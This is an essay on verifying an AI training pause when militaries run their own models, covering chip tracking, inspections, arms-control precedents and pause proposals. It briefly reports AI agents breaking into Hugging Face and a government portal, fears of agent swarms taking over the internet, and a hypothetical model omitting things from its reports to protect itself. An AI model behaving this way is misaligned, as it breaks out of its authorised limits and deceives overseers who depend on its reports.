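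Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects. Jason Ross Arnold has called the difficulty of tracking a rival's progress an observability problem. Counting chips helps only a little, because a laboratory may improve its methods without buying more. Supporters of MAIM reply that laboratories are poorly protected against spies, so states can learn a good deal about them. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted a clearer, much earlier threshold, before AI progress becomes too fast for outsiders to follow. Such a threshold, if both states knew about it, would be close to an agreed pause with sabotage as the penalty.

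Military use makes sabotage more dangerous. Frontier developers also supply the armed forces, so a state that attacked one of their data centres to stop a training run might also interrupt military work, or appear to be trying to. The targeted state could then treat the sabotage as the start of a war. Preparing such attacks would also worsen the security dilemma, because it increases the reward for striking first.

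Accidents are another danger. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and Australia later said that one had breached a government health data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if something similar happened between the United States and China, neither could easily assure the other that it wasn't a deliberate attack. Giving that assurance would be even harder if both governments already expected sabotage.

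Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. On 22 November 2026 he published an essay warning that people might lose control of a superintelligence far more capable than they are. VOA reports that he wants researchers to leave the "default path".

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise relations in general, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

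The main result came that November, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement, but it was not binding and set up no inspections. Each gave up little by agreeing, because neither had announced any wish to let software launch a nuclear weapon. The statement shows that the two governments could agree on a limit to military AI despite their rivalry, though the limit covered only one use and did not restrict the training of AI models.

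Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI. At their Washington summit in September, they formally established it and agreed on a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. According to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". China's text still used "AI".

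Bessent said before the November summit that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging these methods would be more useful for a future pause than a general statement of principle, because governments can't agree on a limit on dangerous capabilities if they measure those capabilities differently.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's account promised more cooperation on AI, while Washington had not yet published its own account, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

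The understanding, as Bessent described it, would change very little even if both leaders kept to it. He didn't define "major" or say how much a person has to do. American forces using Maven already have a person order each strike. In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

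Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day. They promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

The competition has continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its lead, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent's remarks largely support his view. Kyle Chan of Brookings calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most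 the relationship allows.

The incident channel may still affect regulation at home. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their big AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Washington would have to place a new legal duty on the companies, the kind of regulation Trump has mostly resisted. Developers can't observe closed military networks, so the Pentagon would have to decide whether to tell Beijing that one of its own secret systems had gone wrong.

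## Could a pause be verified if armed forces run their own models?

States could probably learn to verify a pause on the largest training runs even while their armed forces kept using finished models, but they have no realistic way to verify what those forces use the models for. Training is easier to verify largely because a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips to train, but only a few dozen to run for a military headquarters.

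### How many chips does each job need?

An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second in practice, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ over 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A training run of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk, would therefore need about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, network and cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts.

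Running the finished model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes. Active parameters are the weights the model uses for any one token, and in many models they are only some of the total. With 100 billion active parameters, a billion tokens a day would take 2 × 10²⁰ operations. One chip does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, so six chips would be enough in the ideal case. In practice an operator would need several times more, because chips spend much of their time waiting for weights from memory and people send requests in bursts. But even 30 chips would draw only about 42 kilowatts.

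Staff sent GenAI.mil about half a million prompts per working day in its first months. If each prompt and its answer came to 2,000 tokens, the total was about a billion tokens a day. Thirty chips could have handled roughly all of that, though agents would need more chips.

Fine-tuning is also easy to hide. It takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so 100 chips could fine-tune the same model on a billion tokens of military text in a little over four hours.

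| Chips | Power | From outside | Time to train with 10²⁶ operations | Tokens a day, ideal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years | 17 billion |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Cooling like a hospital's or hotel's | 8 years | 170 billion |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | Large cooling plant on a fairly small building | 290 days | 1.7 trillion |
| 29,000 | 40 MW | As above, but larger | 100 days | 5 trillion |
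| 100,000 | 140 MW | Very hard to hide | 29 days | 17 trillion |

The descriptions in the third column draw on *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), in which Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well each proposed verification method works as sites get smaller. They work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail.

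### Finding the chips

A chip register would record every powerful AI chip and follow it from the factory to a known data centre. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an international database of this kind, with monitors at all the relevant factories. This is feasible for new chips because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. In the worst case, governments could stop production at any factory that monitors couldn't track.

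Older chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. If those were as powerful as H100s, they would be enough for more than 30 of the training runs in the example at once.

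Even a complete register would have gaps at military sites. A government could use a national-security exemption to keep its own purchases off the register. It could also rent chips from a cloud company, and the register would then list the company instead of the government. Nor would an owner's name show where the chips are. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the chips.

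Satellites can look for those buildings without anybody's permission. A site with 10,000 chips needs a large cooling plant, which is unusual on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2025 test of Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The evidence for a 10-megawatt detection limit is this one small test, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

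Electricity records are of limited use for finding data centres. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Millions of ordinary commercial customers each draw about as much power as a 100-kilowatt data centre. A military base with its own generators could stay out of a utility's records, and a state can close its airspace to aircraft that might be used to inspect a site more closely.

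This assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten say, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. A site in that range could finish the run in the example in one to ten months. Armed forces are better placed than any company to build one, since they already have guarded land, underground halls and reasons for refusing visitors. They could also split a run among many smaller sites, which developers are getting better at.

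Large training runs are normally visible and hard to hide, though a determined state might manage it. Running a trained model is nearly invisible, because a container of chips that could serve a whole army looks like any other container.

### Finding out what known chips are doing

Once a verifier has found a cluster, it still has to determine what the cluster is running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at RAND, describes chips that would report on their own activity. When such a chip starts, a feature called secure boot checks that its basic software is an approved version. That software records which code and data the chip used for each result, then signs the record with a secret key held inside the chip. A verifier can check the signature to confirm that nobody has altered the record.

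This would give the most detailed view of any method, but only if the chip's owner can't tamper with it. Chip security has a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. An army could take its own chips apart in a laboratory and would have far more time and money than the student did. Many existing chips might also need replacing, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

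Armed forces would have their own reason to distrust such chips. Nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), so a Chinese general couldn't be certain that the reporting feature in an American chip did nothing else. On a network with no outside connection, somebody would also have to carry the records out by hand.

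Separate devices attached to the cluster avoid some of these problems, because engineers from both sides could agree on a simple design and inspect it. Power meters could show how heavily the chips were being used, and network taps could sample the data passing between chips. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. Baker and colleagues are less optimistic about network taps, because the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the chips, and full coverage could take millions of devices.

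The simplest use of these measurements is workload classification, which means working out from signals such as power draw whether a cluster is training a model or running one. A training pause depends on this distinction, so even a rough answer would help. But Baker and colleagues judge classification too coarse to complete any of a verifier's main tasks alone. Training and running models also overlap, because developers now train models partly by having them produce huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones. Classification doesn't help with limits on use, because a chip does the same kind of work whether the model is summarising intercepted messages or a travel policy.

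A verifier could also compare all the computing the owner declares for a cluster with what the meters suggest its chips could have done. A large gap would point to undeclared work, but a small one could just be measurement error. If that error were 5% (an invented figure) at a site of 29,000 chips, the work of 1,450 chips could go undetected, which is far too few for a secret frontier training run but plenty for secret military use.

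The verifier could check a declaration by rerunning random parts of the declared training on trusted chips and comparing the results. The owner would have to supply the code, the data and copies of the model from different stages of training. A company might agree to this if it had enough protection against theft, but an intelligence agency that had trained its model on intercepted conversations would be very unlikely to.

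### People who might talk

Large AI projects are hard to keep secret because so many people work on them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A whistleblower programme could give such staff regular private meetings with inspectors, anonymity and rewards for reporting violations. It needs no new technology, so governments could start one sooner than almost any of the technical methods. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their accounts.

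Whistleblowing works much less well at a military site. The staff have security clearances, and telling a foreign inspector about a classified computer is normally a serious crime. A commander who wanted to run a forbidden application would need only a few people and could choose them for their loyalty. Secretly training a model would take more people today, but that number may fall as AI models take over more of the engineering.

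Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other state's cooperation, by recruiting sources, intercepting messages or breaking into networks. There is precedent for this in nuclear inspections, where the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But closed military networks are among the hardest targets for a spy. A government that did find proof of cheating might not publish it for fear of exposing its source, and other countries would then have to decide whether to believe the accusation. Smaller states would mostly have to trust the United States and China to monitor each other.

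### What an inspector might learn

Inspectors with access to a military cluster could settle many of these questions, but they might also learn what the military uses it for. The prompts would show which places and people interested the analysts. With a copy of the weights, a rival could use the model itself or search for ways to fool it. Even power readings could hint at a coming attack, since use at a headquarters would probably rise in the days before one. Declaring a cluster's location would also make it easier for enemies to target.

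Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political problem for some AI agreements. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published their report, says an ideal scheme would show that a state was following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure.

The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. This let inspectors check compliance while learning little else. Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, say that AI has no comparable test that could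 detect harmful behaviour in advance.

### How mature are the remedies?

The most ambitious remedy is to have computers check the secret data and give the inspector only the result. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which equipment at the inspected site turns each piece of data it uses into a cryptographic commitment, a short string that doesn't reveal the data but would no longer match if anyone changed it. The site gives these strings to the other state, then sends the data itself, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together. Computers there check the data against the strings, run the other state's tests, and release only a result such as "pass" or "fail".

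Parts of this already exist. Some leading AI chips offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can see. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of confidential computing. A second way of making the commitments, which uses special networking equipment, needs more research, and the neutral data centre is still a proposal.

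An army would risk much more than a company by using such a centre, because it would be sending classified prompts to a building that a rival helped to guard, and a single undiscovered flaw could expose them all.

Harack and colleagues suggest some easier remedies. They advise states to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced weapons, so that inspectors who come to see the chips see nothing else. Any government could start doing this now. They also suggest research into data centres built in containers, which inspectors could check and fit with monitors before an army moved them to a secret location. This would keep the location secret, but the monitors could still reveal prompts unless they reported very little.

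Another option is to leave small military clusters uninspected. An army with 1,000 chips could process up to 170 billion tokens a day but would need about eight years for the training run in the example. The limit would have to apply to all of an army's uninspected chips together, because the army could otherwise link many small sites. It would also have to fall over time, because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability. Even then, the limit would barely restrict fine-tuning.

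Harack and colleagues estimate that states can't verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, which makes their estimate more relevant here than most forecasts. Even after those five years, they expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons, because weapons move around and governments are especially unwilling to let others inspect them.

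Five years of serious work on verification would cost far more than anyone has publicly committed. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million more, announced in 2025, for hardware methods in general. The Pentagon's computing request for fiscal 2027 alone is close to $30 billion. In April, Harack (2026) argued in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing secrets. That may be right in the long run, but in July Koopmanschap and Barten still considered parts of monitoring known sites unsolved.

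### The chemical weapons precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how inspectors can enter a military site without learning everything about it. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The host can't refuse. Only the treaty's executive council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours.

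Once inspectors arrive, the host can use "managed access" to protect its secrets. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals. Inspectors can ask to choose rooms at random, so the host can't be sure which ones they will see.

These rules would suit a search for hidden clusters, because an inspector could walk through a suspicious hall on a military base and see whether it contained thousands of AI chips without reading any screens. The rules would work badly at a cluster that a state had already declared, where covering the equipment and logging off the computers would hide what the inspector had come to check.

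The delay before an inspection is also a problem. The host can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Nerve agents leave chemical traces that can last for weeks, but a forbidden training run leaves a file that its owner can copy elsewhere and delete in much less than 108 hours. The chips would still be there, but a training pause would allow a military to have them, whereas the convention treats a stock of nerve agent as a violation in itself.

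In the convention's first 25 years, no member demanded a challenge inspection, although several publicly accused others of cheating. One likely reason is that finding nothing would appear to clear the accused. A similar right to demand inspections in an AI agreement might deter some cheating, but a government that relied on it would have to be willing to use it.

### The biological weapons precedent

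The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections that might have exposed the secret Soviet programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons programme, but Western governments learned its size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

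The case supports relying on human sources, but shows that they can be slow. A workforce of tens of thousands kept most of the secret for about 15 years. Suspicion alone wasn't enough to expose it, even after a leak that killed dozens of people.

Governments later negotiated from 1995 to 2001 to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect its companies' secrets and its own biodefence work. Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons why verification has failed: the field includes both governments and private companies, research capability has spread around the world, and most of the technology has civilian uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

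They are probably right about the use of models. A military that runs a downloaded model in a container is at least as hard to monitor as a small biological laboratory, and it can copy the model more easily than a laboratory can grow a germ. The comparison is much weaker for frontier training. A state can develop a biological weapon with equipment common in medicine and brewing, but a 10²⁶-operation training run needs tens of thousands of chips that only a few factories can make. Inspectors monitoring such runs would have far more to look for than anyone who tried to monitor Biopreparat.

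## What could a pause do about models already in military service?

Anyone drafting a pause has to decide whether armed forces may keep the models they already use, even if inspectors can't find every copy. The best-known proposals for slowing AI deal mostly with future models and contain little about those already in military use.

### What the proposals would bind

The 2023 open letter was addressed to "all AI labs", but its signatories wanted the six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 to "include all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. (The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill from March 2026, reproduces the passage.) An army training such a model would surely have been a key actor. But the signatories didn't ask anyone to stop using finished models, so Microsoft could still have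 put GPT-4 on its Top Secret cloud.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. About 290 H100 chips would perform that many operations in 100 days. The treaty would bind states, including their armed forces, so a military training run above the limit would also be a breach.

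MIRI's draft lets people keep using today's models, but any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit. GenAI.mil's early traffic would have required roughly 30, too many for an unmonitored site. This is by far the most demanding of the five proposals for armed forces to follow.

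The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 had 1,224 signatories from frontier laboratories, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*). The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools are for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), so the request does not yet restrict anyone, military or civilian.

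Anthropic's chief executive goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposing that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. But employees without a security clearance can't look inside a classified network, so evaluators with the same access couldn't either. Amodei also writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training". His later steps are coordination among companies in democratic countries and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Coordination with authoritarian governments has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.

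By the end of November, Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlines a law that includes speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors.

Only one of the five could become binding American law, the bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has rules in place. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, says the ban covers any "person or entity". The summary neither mentions nor exempts the armed forces.

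The bill may not bind the Pentagon, because it doesn't name it. In *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied its long-standing presumption that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. The bill's words "or entity" might overcome that presumption, but naming the Pentagon would be safer. The penalties also don't suit a government department, since Congress can hardly impose a "corporate death penalty" on one. The bill would still reach most military AI indirectly, because the Pentagon buys its frontier models from companies, which clearly count as entities.

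The Sanders bill could also affect models already in service. The new agency would monitor frontier models throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as conducting "unauthorized cyberattacks", though an attack that the National Security Agency (NSA) ordered would presumably be authorised. The bill's definition of superintelligence could matter more, because it includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, and Amodei already describes AI as surpassing people "in domain after domain". If a court agreed that a current model qualified, the agency would have to supervise the destruction of a model that the Pentagon might be using.

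| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Models already in service | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter (2023) | AI laboratories and "all key actors" | Stay in use | The laboratories, or else governments |
| MIRI's draft treaty (2025) | States, including their armed forces | Stay in use, with larger clusters under monitoring | The member states, through inspectors |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July 2026) | Nobody yet | Stay in use | Nobody yet |
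| Amodei's essay (September 2026) | AI companies first, states later | Stay in use | Embedded evaluators, then governments |
| Sanders bill (September 2026) | Any "person or entity" | The agency monitors them and supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities | A new federal agency |

### An exempt training run can produce the forbidden model

A pause would be easiest to negotiate if it exempted the military, because defence ministries would have little reason to oppose it and inspectors would not need to enter military bases.

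A military exemption would weaken a pause on frontier training more than it weakens most bans, because a training run produces a general model. If a government bans a polluting engine but lets the army keep it in tanks, only the tanks go on polluting. If the army's contractor trains a model larger than the pause allows, that model can write civilian software and design the next model as readily as it can summarise intercepted messages. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes, small enough to copy onto a portable drive. Other developers could also train smaller models on the exempt model's answers. One exempt run could therefore undo much of the pause's effect.

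The danger of losing control of a model doesn't depend on who ordered the model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any customer was involved. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. A swarm that escaped from a military laboratory would do the same harm, and military secrecy might delay news of the escape.

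A military exemption would also legally permit the kind of training runs that the pause was meant to prevent. China would have to assume that the Pentagon's exempt runs were as large as the forbidden ones, and the United States would assume the same about the PLA's. Each would then use its own exemption, and the pause would restrict only civilian companies without military contracts.

### Submarine reactors and warships' fuel

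Two older agreements made special arrangements for armed forces, one of them much more carefully than the other.

Countries that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. Paragraph 14 of the agency's standard safeguards agreement lets a country take material out of inspection for a military use other than explosives. The usual example is a submarine reactor, whose fuel may be suitable for a bomb. The country must tell the agency what it is doing, promise not to make weapons with the material, and keep the agency informed of the amount and type it has taken out. The agency doesn't see classified details. Inspections resume once the material returns to peaceful use. No country had used paragraph 14 when Australia announced in 2021 that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines.

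Paragraph 14 suspends the inspections but leaves the ban on making bombs in force. A pause could do the same by letting armed forces run a declared number of chips without inspections while the limit on training still applied to them. This would work only if the number of chips were too small for a frontier training run. A model is also harder to account for than uranium, because it can be copied.

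The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was less strict about military fuel. Countries had to count the fuel their forces burned at home, although people often say the protocol exempted armed forces altogether. A decision that governments adopted alongside it excluded emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter from national totals, along with emissions from fuel for international flights and voyages, whether civilian or military. Countries were to report these emissions separately.

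The harm from the Kyoto Protocol's military exemption was roughly proportional to its size. In 2022, Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory estimated that armed forces caused about 5.5% of the world's greenhouse-gas emissions. Even if the protocol had ignored all of these emissions, civilian cuts would still have helped the climate. But a pause that exempted 5% of the world's AI computing might achieve almost nothing, because that is enough to train a frontier model.

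The Pentagon had pressed for the Kyoto exemption and American negotiators got it, but the United States never ratified the protocol. A concession to the armed forces may remove one objection to an agreement, but a government with other objections can win the concession and still not join.

### Including the armed forces

If a pause applied equally to the armed forces, no laboratory could escape it by signing a defence contract. But the armed forces would have to give up better models while preparing for a war against an enemy that might have broken the rules. They would also have to let inspectors near secret work, so many governments would refuse.

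The loss would be smaller than it sounds, because many military AI systems need very little computing. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes models deployed by Ukraine's forces that have only millions of parameters, about a thousand times fewer than the smallest LLMs. They run on cheap computer modules roughly 14 times less powerful than a leading Nvidia chip. The paper also describes a Chinese dataset for teaching a program to recognise the radars and missile launchers on American destroyers. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would not affect the Ukrainian models or the Chinese dataset.

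Gupta and Reddie draw the opposite lesson, that computing thresholds give false reassurance because dangerous systems fall below them. They are right about weapons, and a government that wants fewer AI-guided drones needs an agreement other than a training pause. But the people who want a pause mostly fear very capable general models, which do take enormous amounts of computing. Because military classifiers need little computing, an army under a pause could keep building its air defences, which helps the case for a pause.

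The harder disagreement is about who would have to join a pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei expects to make the risks very small through careful development, and seems to think a domestic slowdown could provide enough time.

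The Pentagon could accept a modest delay and stay ahead throughout if Amodei is right. But if no American lead is long enough, as Lifland believes, a pause that left out the PLA would fail. Fully including the military in a pause is worthwhile only under an agreement with China, because an American military that paused indefinitely by itself would eventually fall behind.

### Stopping the next model and keeping this one

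A compromise would stop large training runs but let everyone, including armed forces, keep the models they have. The 2023 letter in effect proposed this. This approach would disrupt commanders' work least, since they would lose no tools, and inspectors could plausibly check compliance.

The main drawback of pausing all training is that models already in service would get worse with age. A model contains no information about events after its training, though a search tool can supply newer documents. Attackers also keep finding new ways to manipulate models, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the model has to summarise. Developers can fix some of these flaws in the surrounding software, but others need further training, so the pause would leave armed forces with known weaknesses that they couldn't repair.

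MIRI's draft allows for this with a separate limit of 10²³ operations on the further training of an existing model. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, so the limit is more than 160 times what such a repair would need. But an army could also use the allowance to make its model better at choosing targets. Developers have also learned to get large gains in ability from further training, so a generous allowance for repairs would weaken the pause.

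Models in service also need repairs, and the Pentagon doesn't have the staff to maintain Claude or Gemini by itself. The companies pay their engineers partly out of what they expect to earn from the next model. A government that wanted to keep a frozen model for ten years would have to pay for its upkeep, as air forces do for aircraft that are no longer in production.

The compromise leaves a worse problem if a model turns out to be dangerous after it has entered service. If officers found that it had been leaving things out of its reports to protect itself, they would want to withdraw it quickly, but by then their work might depend on it. In September, Cameron Stanley said the Pentagon was putting frontier companies' models into "a lot of different workflows", including contracting, intelligence and logistics, according to MeriTalk. In the Army's exercises, about 20 people using Maven did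 the work of a targeting cell of more than 2,000, so a commander who lost the software would have far too few people to do the same work without it.

Armed forces could prepare to withdraw the models by training without them. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigation by the stars in 2015, partly in case an enemy disabled GPS. Regular exercises with the models switched off would make withdrawal more feasible and show commanders how much they rely on the software. The exercises would need no treaty, and they would also help if an enemy cut off the data centre.

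### What happened when the Pentagon tried to remove Claude

The closest thing to a test of withdrawing a model from military use began in March 2026, when the Pentagon gave its offices and contractors 180 days to stop using Claude after designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to press reports, the Pentagon's memo allowed exemptions for critical missions with no workable alternative. So even officials who called Claude a security risk expected that some units couldn't do without it.

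The deadline passed in early September. The Pentagon hasn't published a count of the systems that still used Claude by then, so outsiders can't say how complete the removal was. The available evidence suggests it was partial. Central Command reportedly kept using Claude in the war with Iran until it had a replacement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites press reports from June, about halfway through the period, that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, to work on offensive cyber operations.

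This is imperfect evidence of technical difficulty. The two sides were in court throughout, and some offices may have waited for the outcome before rebuilding anything. The NSA may also have kept Anthropic's help because it wanted a better model, not because it couldn't replace the old one.

In other ways, Claude was an easy case, because the Pentagon's leaders wanted it gone and several rivals were eager to replace it. Yet preparing ChatGPT just for unclassified work took more than six months, longer than the 180-day removal period. Under a pause that withdrew every frontier model, an office would have no rival product to switch to, and its commanders would probably want to keep the models they had. A pause that required withdrawal should therefore allow well over 180 days and start with the uses that are easiest to replace.

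### Banning particular uses

Governments could ban the uses they fear most without restricting training. The 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on nuclear weapons came close to such a ban. In June 2026 Amodei suggested banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That would protect Americans from their own government but would not restrict the armed forces abroad.

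Limits like these attract support from people who would oppose a pause. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The armed forces would also give up almost nothing if software were banned from making nuclear launch decisions.

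A narrow ban can miss the step where a model does the damage. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A ban on letting software launch missiles would not have applied to that system, because it only reported them, and would not apply today to an LLM that summarised warning data for a president with a few minutes to decide. A useful rule would have to cover warnings as well as launch orders, for instance by requiring that somebody see the original sensor data.

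Broader definitions cover too much. Gupta and Reddie would count an AI system as weaponised if someone uses it to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or if it has the immediate capability to do so. This covers the small systems that computing thresholds miss, but it could also cover a program that schedules supply trucks, because good logistics is an advantage in war, and any commercial model that can find serious software flaws, whatever its developer intended. A ban on everything that fits the definition would come close to banning frontier models.

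A ban on particular uses, whichever ones it lists, doesn't slow the arrival of more capable models, and other states can't check what an officer types into a model. Such a ban suits nuclear command better than most military work, because there are few nuclear command systems and each government has its own strong reasons to keep a person in charge of them.

### A government can also order a halt

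State involvement could make parts of a pause easier. A government pays for its armed forces' computers, owns the bases that house them and decides who gets a security clearance. Once it decides to stop something, its officers have to obey, whereas a company that stops can't order its competitors to do the same.

The US government can act quickly against an AI developer without a treaty or new law. On a Friday afternoon in June 2026, it imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, ordering that all foreign nationals be cut off, and the models stayed off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. But the government can also exempt its own agencies from such orders. This one didn't apply to them, so the NSA could presumably keep using the models while the public waited.

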